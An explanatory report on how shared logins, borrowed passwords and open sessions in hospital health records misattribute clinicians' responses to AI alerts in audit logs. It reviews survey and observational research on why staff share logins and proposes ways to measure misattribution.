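# Shared logins, workarounds and accountability for AI-assisted decisions in health care

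## How a hospital record names the person behind an AI-assisted decision

A hospital keeps its patients' notes, test results, orders and medication charts in an electronic health record, which doctors and nurses often use on shared computers. The system also keeps an audit log, an automatic, time-stamped list of which account did what to which patient's record. Hospitals first collected these logs to trace improper access (Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*). Lawyers now use them in malpractice cases and researchers use them to study how clinicians work.

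Electronic health records increasingly show AI recommendations, such as risk scores, alerts, drafted notes and suggested orders. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 377 US health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff follow these recommendations, and who rejected a particular one, will usually start with the audit log. The accuracy of the answer depends on the log's attribution, meaning the link between a logged action and the person or AI system that performed it.

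### From login to signature

To log in, a person presents a credential to prove their identity. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes guidance on the US rules for protecting health data. Its *HIPAA Security Series* (2005) sorts credentials into something the person knows (a password or PIN), something the person has (a smart card or token) and something bodily, such as a fingerprint. The system lets the user in if the credential matches what it has on file, so a colleague who types the right password gets in as easily as the account's owner.

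A session begins with an authentication event, such as a login, and ends with a termination event, such as a logout, according to NIST's *Session*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency. NIST's guideline *Session Management* warns that continually asking users for their credentials gives them a reason to find workarounds. Sessions avoid this by having the user log in once, after which the server issues a secret to the user's software. From then on, the server checks for that secret rather than verifying the person's identity again.

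Timers limit the damage when someone leaves without logging out. An inactivity timeout closes the session after a period without use, and an overall timeout closes it after a fixed period regardless of use. But any activity resets the inactivity timer, so if a second person sits down at an open session and keeps working, their work keeps the session open under the first person's name.

Actions during the session add rows to the audit log. The rows below are invented, but their columns follow real examples from a record system made by Epic, published in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

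| Account | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| dr.a | 3318 | Chart review: notes | 01:47:32 |
| dr.a | 3318 | Chart review: medications tab selected | 01:49:10 |
| nurse.c | 3342 | Flowsheet data saved | 01:50:44 |
| dr.a | 3318 | Progress note signed | 01:55:21 |

Li and colleagues collected four months of logs from one neonatal intensive care unit. The logs contained 2,840,249 actions by 3,303 workers on the records of 382 patients, or roughly 7,400 rows per patient. Because such a file is too long to read in full, an investigator filters it by patient, hour or account and finds whatever name is in the account column.

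Some entries also need a signature. On paper, the signer made a mark by hand, but in an electronic record a signature can be a click that copies the name of the logged-in account into another field. *Electronic health records* (Victoroff, 2012), a satirical editorial by a physician who had also developed record systems, illustrates the problem with imaginary hospital staff. An IT specialist boasts of all the data stamped on every entry, then adds that "we can't tell you who actually signed in." A nurse reports that whoever logs in first gets their name on everything done at that terminal all day. Victoroff calls these jokes burlesque, but their technical point is sound. A signature made by a click inside a session adds no evidence of identity beyond the login, which may have happened hours earlier.

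### Whose account, and whose hands

A log entry is good evidence that someone used a particular account to perform a particular action on a particular record, but not of who that person was. Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, examined seven logs from four Portuguese hospitals. Their list of essential fields defines "User" as "User Credentials", which is the more accurate label. They judged only three of the seven logs complete. In the one log for which they could calculate it, 1.6% of actions were timestamped after logout, so recorded session times can be wrong even when no one has misbehaved. The samples date from 2011 and 2012, and Portugal had no law requiring complete audit logs, so the percentages may not apply to modern American or British systems.

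The gap between account and person matters because staff don't always log out and sometimes lend their passwords. CMS acknowledges in its guidance that workers will sometimes forget to log off or lack the time. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists. They concluded that workarounds, ways of getting work done that depart from what the system or the rule intends, were the norm in computer access and that staff often "taught" them "as correct practice". A unit has a workaround culture when its staff treat a workaround as normal and pass it on to newcomers.

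Several workarounds put the wrong name, or no person's name, in the log:

- An open session is one that its owner leaves running and another person then uses. Koppel and colleagues cite an earlier observer who saw clinicians offer their logged-in session to the next user as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.
- A borrowed login is the use of another person's credential, with or without consent. A physician interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* could imagine a busy doctor taking a phone call about a medicine and telling the caller to "just fix it".
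- A generic account belongs to a whole ward or a device, so its rows name no one in particular.

An entry that names someone other than the person who acted is a misattribution. Interviews and observation are strong evidence that shared logins and workarounds exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

Even careful research that uses audit logs can miss shared logins. Li and colleagues inferred who works with whom from when different accounts were active in the same patient's record. To check the result, they asked unit staff how likely different pairs were to work together in the record. Pairs that the log analysis had marked as likely scored higher, 3.54 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. But the questions were about roles, such as a neonatal nurse and a neonatologist. If a nurse worked in a neonatologist's open session, the analysis would not include the nurse, and the staff survey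 would not reveal the omission.

### When the entry concerns an AI recommendation

Hospitals have used some form of deterioration alert for decades. In 1997 Morgan and colleagues introduced a paper chart on which nurses turned five vital signs into a single warning score, according to *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, a 2026 review. Software now does the scoring and sends the warning. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a Canadian hospital study of one such system, CHARTwatch, in which both bedside nurses and the charge nurses who run a shift used the risk information.

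*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail what happens between an AI system's output and a human response. The model, COMPOSER, ran in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour it estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next four hours. A score above the threshold triggered an alert, but the alert appeared only when a nurse had that patient's chart open. Staff may therefore see an AI system's recommendation well after the system produces it, and a record that holds only one of those times is incomplete.

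The nurse could then choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". More than half of the responses were the last option, which amounts to accepting the recommendation. Choosing "no infection suspected" is an override, a recorded human decision not to follow an AI recommendation or other system warning. An override can be the right decision. Earlier work had found that only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at the sensitivity the team had chosen, so a nurse who never overrode one would have been wrong most of the time. For about 5.9% of alerts, nurses left the chart without choosing anything. This is ignoring a recommendation, which is easy to confuse with overriding but leaves no decision on record. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the trial, describes the 5.9% as alerts "dismissed",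 although the figure excludes alerts that nurses looked at and rejected. With a drafted note or message, the clinician can also edit the text before signing, and the final version then mixes human and machine wording.

The audit logs of health records do not capture the use of AI models, according to Noori and colleagues, who propose a separate log for AI called MedLog. This is because the minimum standards do not require it. CDC's documentation for its *eCR Viewer* software lists what a compliant US log must contain, including the date and time, the patient, the user and the type of action, but nothing about a model's output. The entries do not have to be detailed either. According to ONC, the US office that certifies record systems, a log need only show that a user opened a patient's medication list, without naming the drug. A vendor can record more, as the San Diego team did with its fixed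 responses, but a hospital cannot assume that its vendor has.

An accountable record of an AI-assisted decision has to answer four questions:

1. What did the AI say?
2. Who saw it?
3. Who decided what to do about it?
4. Who answers for that decision?

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review of AI in surgical consent, gives a similar list. It recommends that the record identify the AI output the clinician reviewed, the output's main limitations and the clinician's interpretation, and that patients be able to identify the clinician and institution responsible. The same reasoning applies at least as well on a ward at night.

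The first question is hard to answer because more than one system may determine what appears on the screen. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a clear-cut score still triggers an alert directly, but a borderline score goes to a language model that helps decide whether the nurse sees an alert. The performer who carries out an action can also be a different person from the responsible person who answers for it. The middle two questions both depend on the account column. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to tie an AI event to one clinician in inpatient teams, which share ward computers, than in an outpatient clinic.

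### The alert at 02:10

The following invented case continues the sample log above and appears again in later sections. Dr A has signed a note at the shared ward computer and hurries to another patient without logging out.

| Time | What happens on the ward | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 01:55 | Dr A signs a note and leaves the session open | dr.a, patient 3318, progress note signed |
| 02:10 | A nurse finds the computer open and goes to patient 3342's chart. A deterioration alert appears. The nurse has just seen the patient, blames a loose sensor for the odd reading, and dismisses the alert | dr.a, patient 3342, deterioration alert overridden |
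| 02:14 | The nurse logs in at another computer and enters the vital signs | nurse.c, patient 3342, flowsheet data saved |

Anyone who reads the log the next morning will conclude that Dr A saw the AI's warning about patient 3342 and overrode it, but Dr A never saw the warning. The false entry is more believable because Dr A may well have been the doctor responsible for the patient that night.

The patient has the most to lose if the nurse is wrong about the sensor. The false entry makes it look as though a doctor has already considered the warning, so colleagues have less reason to call one. The dismissal may also silence the alert. In San Diego, a response of "no infection suspected" stopped the alert for eight hours. A lockout of that length on this ward would run until 10:10, well into the day shift.

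Dr A's problem arises later if the patient is harmed and a lawyer asks for the log. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) warns that overrides leave an electronic record that can lead to liability after an adverse event. According to the trade article *What if it's the EP's word against an EMR timestamp*, a doctor's claim never to have seen a result often went unchallenged when records were on paper, but if a log entry contradicts the claim, "all the EP can do is settle." (An EP is an emergency physician and an EMR is an electronic medical record.) This is a trade publication's advice, not a rule of law, and Tewfik and colleagues note that studies have found audit logs inaccurate to varying degrees. Still, it gives a fair idea of the pressure on Dr A to settle, even though Dr A's denial would be true.

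The record does not show that the nurse made the decision. Nobody will ask the nurse about the loose sensor, which may have been a good reason for the dismissal, or correct the nurse's judgement if it was a bad one. If the truth comes out, the nurse may have to answer for the dismissal and also for using Dr A's session, which everyone on the ward may do. Koppel and colleagues found that workarounds generally went unpunished until something like a breach of a patient's record made them obvious to leaders.

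Responses recorded under the wrong name also mislead the team that monitors the AI. Boussina and colleagues checked their model's performance every two weeks and used nurses' recorded responses to help explain why some patients got antibiotics sooner. The commentary on their trial took the low share of unanswered alerts as a sign of remarkable buy-in among nurses. Conclusions like these depend on recording each response under the name of the person who gave it. On the invented ward, the monitoring team would count a doctor's rejection that never happened and miss a nurse's, and if it asked Dr A for the reason, it would learn nothing about the sensor. A single wrong row can matter a good deal because each nurse gets few alerts, with an average of 1.65 per month in San Diego.

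## Finding out how and why staff share logins

The nurse in the 02:10 case used Dr A's session because it was available. To reduce false entries like that one, a hospital has to find out how often its staff work under each other's names and what they gain by it. Staff have good reasons to keep quiet, since sharing a password breaks hospital rules and sometimes the law. Researchers have tried to find out anyway by following clinicians through their shifts, interviewing them, sending out anonymous questionnaires and comparing computer records with what happens at the bedside.

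### Watching and interviewing clinicians

For their study of computer access, Koppel and colleagues interviewed people, mostly face to face, and went back to several with further questions. They also collected reports from medical discussion lists and shadowed clinicians at work. They found workarounds that staff would be unlikely to put in an incident report. Whole units shared one password for a medical device and taped the password to it. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the proximity sensors that were meant to end a session when the user walked away. At another, the most junior member of the medical team was assigned to press the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session would time out.

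Heckle (2011), in *Security Dilemma*, saw clinicians pass on their logged-in sessions as a courtesy. According to Koppel and colleagues, Heckle also found that IT staff had added a quick key sequence for logging out but had missed some machines, so a clinician who used it on one of those could walk away still logged in without knowing it.

One physician in the study complained about a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes. Logging back in took one minute, and the physician estimated that this used up almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day, or about 11% of it. At that rate, the physician was logging in roughly 90 times a day, about once every nine minutes.

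This is a complaint rather than a measurement. It would be exactly right only if the physician returned to the dictation system about every nine minutes from morning to night, each time after at least five minutes away, and never stopped for a meal. But even if the true figure were half as large, the physician would still lose 45 minutes a day.

Koppel and colleagues don't report how many of their interviewees shared logins, or how often, and discussion lists tend to attract the most striking stories.

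Observers can easily miss login sharing. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a Dutch study, drew on 17 interviews in one hospital's internal medicine department and record-system support team, and on observation of six people using the system for 60 or 70 minutes each. The researchers never saw anyone share login details. Most interviewees denied doing it, and no physician admitted to it, but five members of the support staff said that it happened. Sharing takes seconds and people hide it from visitors, so less than seven hours of observation had little chance of catching it. The support staff probably had less to lose than the physicians by talking about it.

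### Asking anonymously

Staff can admit to sharing logins more easily when a survey is anonymous and carefully worded. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, thought that asking people whether they had ever shared their own password would sound like an accusation. They asked whether anyone had ever shared a password with the respondent, which attributes the rule-breaking to someone else. This question is also more useful for judging an audit log, because the person who receives a password can then act under someone else's name.

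Over a year from January 2014, researchers put four questions in Hebrew to their colleagues and to members of Facebook groups for medical staff. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) had received a colleague's password. The 171 who gave a number had received 4.75 passwords on average, and one had received 25. All 45 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, had received at least one, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses (57.5%).

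The headline figure is uncertain because the respondents selected themselves. The survey reached an estimated 2,500 people and about 12% answered. People with a story to tell or an interest in privacy were probably more likely to do so. If none of the 2,200 who didn't answer had ever received a password, the true share would be under 9%. If all of them had, it would be about 97%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey data alone aren't enough to narrow the range. I am more willing to trust the gap between residents and nurses, since self-selection would have to work quite differently in the two groups to produce it.

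The word "ever" also means that a senior physician who borrowed a login once as an intern counts the same as a resident who borrows one every night, so the figure can't be used to calculate what share of log entries are wrong.

Stobert, Barrera and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments*, surveyed Canadian emergency staff in spring 2019 through the mailing lists of six professional organisations. They received 347 completed surveys from more than 1,500 invitations, 83% of them from doctors. They write that 53% "regularly" used a system under another person's login, but they asked whether respondents *ever* did so, yes or no, so 53% is the share who had done it at least once. They also left out residents, the one group in which every Israeli respondent had received a password, so the share across a whole emergency department might be higher.

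The two percentages measure different things. The Israeli survey counted people who had received a password, whether or not they used it. The Canadian survey counted people who had worked under someone else's login, which could include using a session that was already open.

### What barcode checks reveal about the record

Medication barcode systems are useful for studying how computer records can differ from what happens on a ward, because the software saves the reason a nurse gives for each departure from the rules. The nurse logs in by scanning a staff badge, then scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software checks that they match. If something doesn't scan or match, the nurse can override the check and enter a reason.

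Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode checks on medicines at five hospitals. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of override logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and for 4.2% of the patient identifications.

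In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides (77%), nurses logged that the barcode would not scan but did not specify whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. People on the ward could see that some labels had torn or crinkled, and that pharmacy staff or others had covered some barcodes with a sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode.

Other workarounds left no trace in the log. Some nurses fixed copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those, so the software recorded a scan of the right patient with no override. Some hospitals also required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk medicine, and the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking. The record then named two nurses although only one had done the check. The 10.3% therefore counts only the departures from procedure that nurses declared.

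Even direct observation probably missed some workarounds, because the nurses knew that someone was watching and the researchers expected this to make them follow the rules more closely. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation, in which observers conceal what they are looking for, in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. This reduces the problem, but staff who later discover the disguise may be less open with the next observer.

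The equipment problems have lasted since 2008. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises an observational study that found barcode problems still widespread. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, reports the themes of materials, system design and work environment only as obstacles to using barcodes.

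### Five causes of sharing

Most of the reasons staff give for sharing logins fall under five causes. Some staff have no permitted way to do the job because they lack an account or the right permissions. Others have a permitted way, but slow logins, timeouts or shared devices make it take a lot of time or effort.

**Missing accounts.** In the survey by Hassidim and colleagues, 77% of students said they had needed the system for work but had no account, compared with 28% of working staff. The figure was 83% among interns (newly qualified doctors) and 10% among nurses. Israeli medical students on clinical rotations may change department every week, while registration is slow and strict, so a student can finish a placement before the account arrives. The survey didn't record the career stage at which each reason applied, so some of these answers may describe an earlier job. In the barcode study,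 some physicians had no login for the barcode system and so didn't routinely check which medicines their patients were taking.

**Missing permissions.** Some staff have an account that doesn't allow the task they need to do. This was a reason for 69% of interns and 15% of nurses. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that on-call doctors hand tasks to juniors without being able to give them the permissions they need. Nurses have a defined list of permitted tasks, which a hospital can copy into the record system, and they can pass other tasks to a doctor. A junior doctor at night may have nobody to pass a task to. Koppel and colleagues add that American residents change service every 30 days and may be asked about a former patient whose record is now closed to them. An AI alert could create the same difficulty if only doctors' accounts could respond to it, because a nurse who knew the answer would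 need a doctor's session to record it.

**Login time.** The dictation system is the extreme case, but repeated logins are common. Of the Canadian emergency staff, 90% had to log into at least some systems more than once a shift, and 43% had to log into every system more than once. Nearly half had to change their passwords every three months. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, interviewed 12 American hospital clinicians, half of whom worked for more than one organisation. One physician who moved between sites kept all the passwords in a "trusty book".

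**Timeouts.** A nurse told Thompson and colleagues that in an emergency the team needs one computer to stay on, but it logs everyone out when nobody touches it for a few minutes. The nurse called this dangerous and wanted a button to keep the session open. Strict session rules can also backfire when a session is left open. One hospital's system refused a login if the person was still logged in elsewhere, and it didn't usefully identify where. A nurse who discovered this on the way into surgery had to take off the sterile gown or shout for a colleague to go and close the session.

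**Shared devices.** Clinicians move between computers in patients' rooms, in corridors and on carts, and each move can mean another login. One nurse in the Dutch hospital attributed login sharing to not having a computer nearby. Heckle saw nurses reserve computers on wheels by draping sweaters over them, hanging up signs with their names or lowering the screen, so that they would not have to log out. A sweater keeps polite colleagues away, but someone in a hurry can still use the logged-in computer.

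Some cases don't fit any of these. Koppel and colleagues describe a city hospital where doctors had to sign death certificates with a digital thumbprint. The scanner could recognise only one doctor's thumbprint, so that doctor signed every certificate, whoever had treated the patient. Elsewhere, nurses taking patients to the operating room, two minutes' walk away, had to record the exact time they arrived. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes. The new software didn't accept future times, so they stayed logged in, turned the monitor off and came back afterwards to enter the time. Anyone who turned the monitor on in the meantime would have found an open session.

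A single workaround can also have many causes. The barcode study linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes it identified. If a ward removes one reason for sharing logins, staff may continue to share them for another.

### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) gives a general account of why people who accept a rule stop following it. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on how much of a burden compliance was and what they expected to get from it. The "budget" is the amount of burden a person will put up with. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance drops, and argued that organisations should use the budget where compliance matters most.

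On a ward, each login, forced password change and locked screen uses up some of a clinician's limited willingness to comply with security demands. The physician with 90 dictation logins has probably used up most of it before reaching the ward computer. Logging out there takes only seconds, but by then the physician is no longer willing to do it. Logging out also mostly benefits other people, such as the patient whose record stays accurate and the team that checks the AI system, while the physician gets little from it on an ordinary night.

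A hospital could test this idea. If the budget is real, dropping a chore of little value, such as a quarterly password change, should improve behaviour at the ward computer even if nothing changes there, and sharing should get worse on busy shifts. However, the evidence comes from a small number of commercial employees, who don't have a sick patient in the room when they skip a security step.

The budget also can't explain every kind of sharing. A student without an account can't comply, however willing, so they have no decision to make about whether compliance is worth the effort. Nor should the budget be read as a conscious calculation at the bedside. Heckle described the daily choice between security and getting the job done as unconscious. This matters for interviews because people who made no conscious choice will still give a reason when a researcher asks for one, and that reason may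 be wrong.

### How sharing becomes normal

A clinician who borrows a login for the first time usually gets the job done, and nothing bad follows. The colleague who lent it can expect the same favour in return. Once several people on a ward do this, refusing starts to look unhelpful, and the clinicians in Heckle's study had come to offer their sessions without being asked. New staff, some of them with no account yet, then learn in their first week that this is how the ward works. The junior who pressed the space bar on everyone's keyboard had been assigned to do it, and by then the team had stopped treating it as a breach.

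None of these researchers followed a ward from its first borrowed login, so the sequence is inferred from wards where sharing was already common. Parts of it have direct support. An experienced nurse told Thompson and colleagues about teaching new nurses which equipment often fails and what to do instead. The nurse meant unreliable technology in general, but staff could pass on knowledge of whose session is usually open in the same way. Hassidim and colleagues cite research suggesting that lower ethical standards spread from person to person, and they worry that staff who get used to sharing passwords will also become less careful with patients' information.

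Login sharing is harder to study once staff see it as normal. Koppel and colleagues warn in the barcode study that some workarounds may have become accepted as "best practices" and so gone uncounted. Staff on such a ward may honestly tell an interviewer that they use no workarounds.

Organisations can also approve workarounds. One software vendor gave users stickers to write their username and password on and attach to the monitor. An interviewee reminded Thompson and colleagues of a hospital in Tennessee where a unit had made overriding the medication cabinets its formal practice because of persistent faults. In 2017 a nurse there selected a paralysing agent instead of a sedative from an ambiguous list, and the patient died.

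### Is it just carelessness?

There is some evidence that staff share passwords because they are careless, and that training or punishment would stop them. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings*, a 2026 review, reports that health workers in Tanzania blamed insufficient training and weak accountability for poor security. The barcode study included inadequate training and ignorance of hospital policy among its 31 causes of workarounds, and focused teaching helped staff use the equipment more efficiently. Koppel and colleagues also found clinicians who shared passwords to read charts that they may have been able to open from their own accounts. Only about a fifth of the Canadian emergency staff had received cybersecurity training, so their behaviour isn't evidence that training fails.

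But much of what the observers saw took thought, such as covering a sensor with a cup, so carelessness describes it poorly. Clinicians also seem to see a point in logins. In a survey by Thompson and colleagues of 303 clinicians in the US, the UK and Canada, 43% thought that a computer that is always logged in impeded care, while only 18% thought that passwords did. Clinicians who had received security training rated the login methods no more favourably than the rest. Stobert and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 352 nurses in Saudi Arabia, most of whom seemed to understand why logins matter, though many shared passwords and sessions anyway.

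The difference between groups is also hard to explain by carelessness. Residents would have to be more careless than nurses, and carelessness wouldn't explain why interns borrow logins when they have no account of their own. Delays in getting accounts explain both the borrowing and who does it. Still, the comparison rests on a survey with a low response rate, and none of these researchers ran an experiment that could settle the question by giving some wards training and others faster access, and having observers count the sharing before and after.

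Much of the case against punishment comes from outside hospitals. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees for *Comply or die is dead* and found that employees saw security as conflicting with their productive work. A 2020 post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, *By revisiting security training through economics principles*, reports that staff often don't adopt the behaviour that policies prescribe. Xie, Blythe and colleagues (2015), in the slides *Science of Human Circumvention of Security*, list laziness, lack of skill and lack of training among the false assumptions that designers make about people who get round security controls. This list is the group's stated position, so it carries less weight than the interviews.

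Punishing hospital staff for sharing logins also makes the sharing harder to detect. The Dutch physicians already denied sharing logins while support staff described it, and firing a few people would probably silence the support staff as well. Some conduct does deserve punishment. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports, and faster logins would not have prevented that. Training might help the nurse at 02:10 if the nurse didn't know that the dismissal would be recorded under Dr A's name. It would help much less if the nurse knew but had no time.

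### Studying one ward

Blythe, Koppel and colleagues argue in *Ethnography of Computer Security Evasions in Healthcare Settings* (2014) that researchers need to interview and observe clinicians and security staff as well as read the rules. A hospital can do this on a small scale in a few weeks.

1. Settle how the hospital will use the findings before anyone starts. Hassidim and colleagues warn that an organisation that asks about password sharing may become legally liable for what it learns, and that staff may be liable for not having reported it. Take legal advice, then tell staff in writing what will stay anonymous.
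2. Put a working nurse and a doctor on the team. Thompson and colleagues had a nurse and an advanced practice provider help write their questions.
3. Compare the ward's rota with the list of accounts. Include students, agency staff and newly arrived residents, and note how many days each person worked before the account was ready.
4. Shadow staff for whole shifts, including nights and handovers. Time the logins. At each shared computer, note whose name is on the screen and who is at the keyboard.
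5. Interview support staff separately from clinicians, and ask everyone about particular events. "What did you do the last time the computer logged you out?" will get further than "Do you share passwords?"
6. Send the whole rota a short anonymous survey, with the indirect question about receiving a password and a time limit such as the past month. Report how many people didn't answer.
7. Sort the findings by cause and show them to the staff, who can correct mistakes. Return to the ward after any change.

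The order can change as the work goes on. The barcode researchers used the reasons in the override logs to decide what to watch next, then used what they saw to interpret the logs.

| Cause | What to look for on the ward | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Missing account | A student or new doctor working under someone else's name | How long did you wait for your own login? |
| Missing permission | A junior calling a colleague over to click one button | Which tasks can't you finish from your own account? |
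| Login time | Passwords on paper, several logins for one patient | Which login do you dread? |
| Timeout | Covered sensors, someone tapping a key to keep the screen awake | What happens to the screen in an emergency? |
| Shared device | Sweaters or name signs on carts, passwords taped to equipment | Where do you go when every computer is taken? |

Searching the audit log for sharing would take much less work, but the log records which account was used and not who was at the keyboard. Some patterns suggest sharing, such as one account being active on two wards in the same minute. But when two people take turns in one open session at the same computer, the log shows a single unbroken run of work under one name.

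People with no account don't appear in the log, however much they use the system. In the 02:10 case, the override under dr.a and the vital signs under nurse.c both look like ordinary night work. An investigator would have to ask the nurse, or have been there, to learn that the same nurse made both entries.

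## Measuring how often the log names the wrong person

To learn how often its log contains false entries like the 02:10 override, a hospital has to compare the log with outside evidence, such as an observer's notes on who was at the keyboard. Surveys of password sharing can't show this because they count people rather than log entries.

### What each workaround does to the record

The damage to the log depends on the workaround. Besides open sessions, borrowed logins and generic accounts, the table includes proxy entry, in which a person or AI system enters notes, orders or responses on someone else's behalf. For example, a nurse may record a decision that a doctor gave by telephone. Scribes and AI drafting tools make proxy entries routinely. The last two rows concern double-checking, where a rule requires a second person to approve what the first proposes.

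| Pattern | What did the AI say? | Who saw it? | Who decided? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | No effect | Log names the owner, who may be at home | Log names the owner | Owner seems responsible |
| Open session | No effect, unless alerts depend on the account's role | Log names whoever logged in last | Log names whoever logged in last | That person seems responsible and may not know the entry exists |
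| Generic account | No effect | Log names a ward or device | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Proxy entry | No effect | Log names the typist | Log names the typist and omits the person who decided | Typist seems responsible for another person's decision |
| One person under two names | No effect | Two people seem to have seen it | Two people seem to have agreed | Second person seems to share responsibility |
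| Two people under one name | No effect | Second reader missing | Second opinion missing | One person seems to have acted alone |

The first column is nearly empty because sharing a login doesn't change what the AI system produced. The exception is a system that selects alerts by the user's role. If it shows a warning only in nurses' accounts, a nurse working in a doctor's open session won't see it, and the log will correctly record that nobody responded.

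False double-checking is the most misleading pattern because the log records a check that never happened. Suppose a hospital requires a senior doctor to approve any override of a high-risk alert. A resident enters the override, finds the senior doctor's session open on the next computer and clicks "approve". The log now shows two doctors agreeing. The opposite error happens when a nurse and a doctor discuss an alert and decide together in the doctor's session. They did what the rule intended, but the log shows one person acting alone. A team that counted second approvals to see whether the rule was working would include the resident's false approval and miss the nurse and doctor's discussion.

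### What researchers have checked so far

Researchers have compared audit logs with direct observation, but mostly to check whether the times are right. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) compared the two for 101 visits to nine primary care doctors at three clinics in northern California. Observers recorded when patients checked in, when staff logged in and out, and when people entered and left the examination room. For most events, the observed and logged times differed by less than 30 seconds on average.

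The method did well on averages but was less exact for single entries. The middle half of the differences for the doctor's login ran from 0.6 minutes in one direction to 1 minute in the other, so at least a quarter of those logins were off by a minute or more. The team also reviewed the visits with the largest discrepancies and adjusted its method to fit them better, so it used the same 101 visits to develop the method and to test it. The log did not record when people entered or left the room. Yan and colleagues call such gaps "black holes", and they found that doctors spent an average of 2.6 minutes in the room before logging in.

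Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, compared the log of a 36-bed children's intensive care unit with screen recordings for 31 clinicians over 91 clinician-days. The two measures of total daily time in the record had a correlation of 0.98, and 84% of the daily totals agreed to within 15 minutes. But the recordings didn't show who was using the computer. If a nurse had worked for an hour in a doctor's open session, the hour would have counted as the doctor's in both the log and the recording, and the correlation would have been just as high.

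Most studies that use audit logs have not validated their results. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reviewed 85 studies and found that 19 had validated their results, nine of them by direct observation. Estimates of the time clinicians spent in the record per visit ranged from 43% too high to 33% too low. A follow-up, *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), covered 102 newer articles, eight of which reported a validation. Six of those checked working hours or time in the record, and only two checked who had dealt with which patient.

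The 2022 review does not list shared logins among the limits that researchers acknowledged in their studies. In 22 articles, researchers noted that logs miss work done away from the record. In 15, they wanted interviews to explain what the logs showed, and in 13 they found the logs too coarse for complicated work. Others worried that their methods counted too much or too little time, or tracked doctors but not nurses. Shared logins may be missing partly because many of the studies looked only at outpatient clinics, where a doctor is more likely to have a computer to themselves.

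Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to testing whether records name the right people, because infection-control teams needed to know who had been near a patient. In *Use of a Real-Time Locating System for Contact Tracing*, Ho, Zhang and colleagues (2020) listed every nurse and doctor named in one day's records for ten patients on two isolation wards in Singapore. The next day they telephoned the staff on the rota and asked who had entered each room. Staff confirmed 17 (24%) of the 71 staff-patient contacts in the records and reported 19 others that were not recorded.

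Ho and colleagues think that staff split the work, with one person putting on protective equipment and going in while another did the paperwork outside. The second person may have logged in properly and written an honest note, which this report calls proxy entry, so the 76% should not be read as the share of names that were false. The staff's answers were probably incomplete too. Location tags placed staff in patients' rooms 56 times, and staff confirmed only 26 of those. Some of the rest may have been visits that people forgot, although the tags counted anyone who was in range for even a second. Still, the name in the record was a poor guide to who had been at the bedside, and a nurse's reason for rejecting an AI warning often comes from having been there.

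Other comparisons have had similar results. *The Use of Contact Tracing Technologies for Infection Prevention and Control Purposes*, a review, summarises a study by Hong and colleagues in which only 30% of staff–patient contacts appeared in both the health record and the contact tracers' list. Nguyen, Kim and colleagues have used logs to identify the staff who form the bedside team in a children's intensive care unit, and they name direct observation as the next step.

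### Watching who responds

A hospital can measure its own rate by posting observers where staff use the record. Each time someone responds to an AI recommendation, the observer writes down the computer, the time, the person at the keyboard and the response. The observer also notes whether anyone else gave the decision, in person or by phone. Later a colleague who has not seen the notes finds each response in the log and copies the account name. Any entry where the account name differs from the name the observer recorded is a misattribution.

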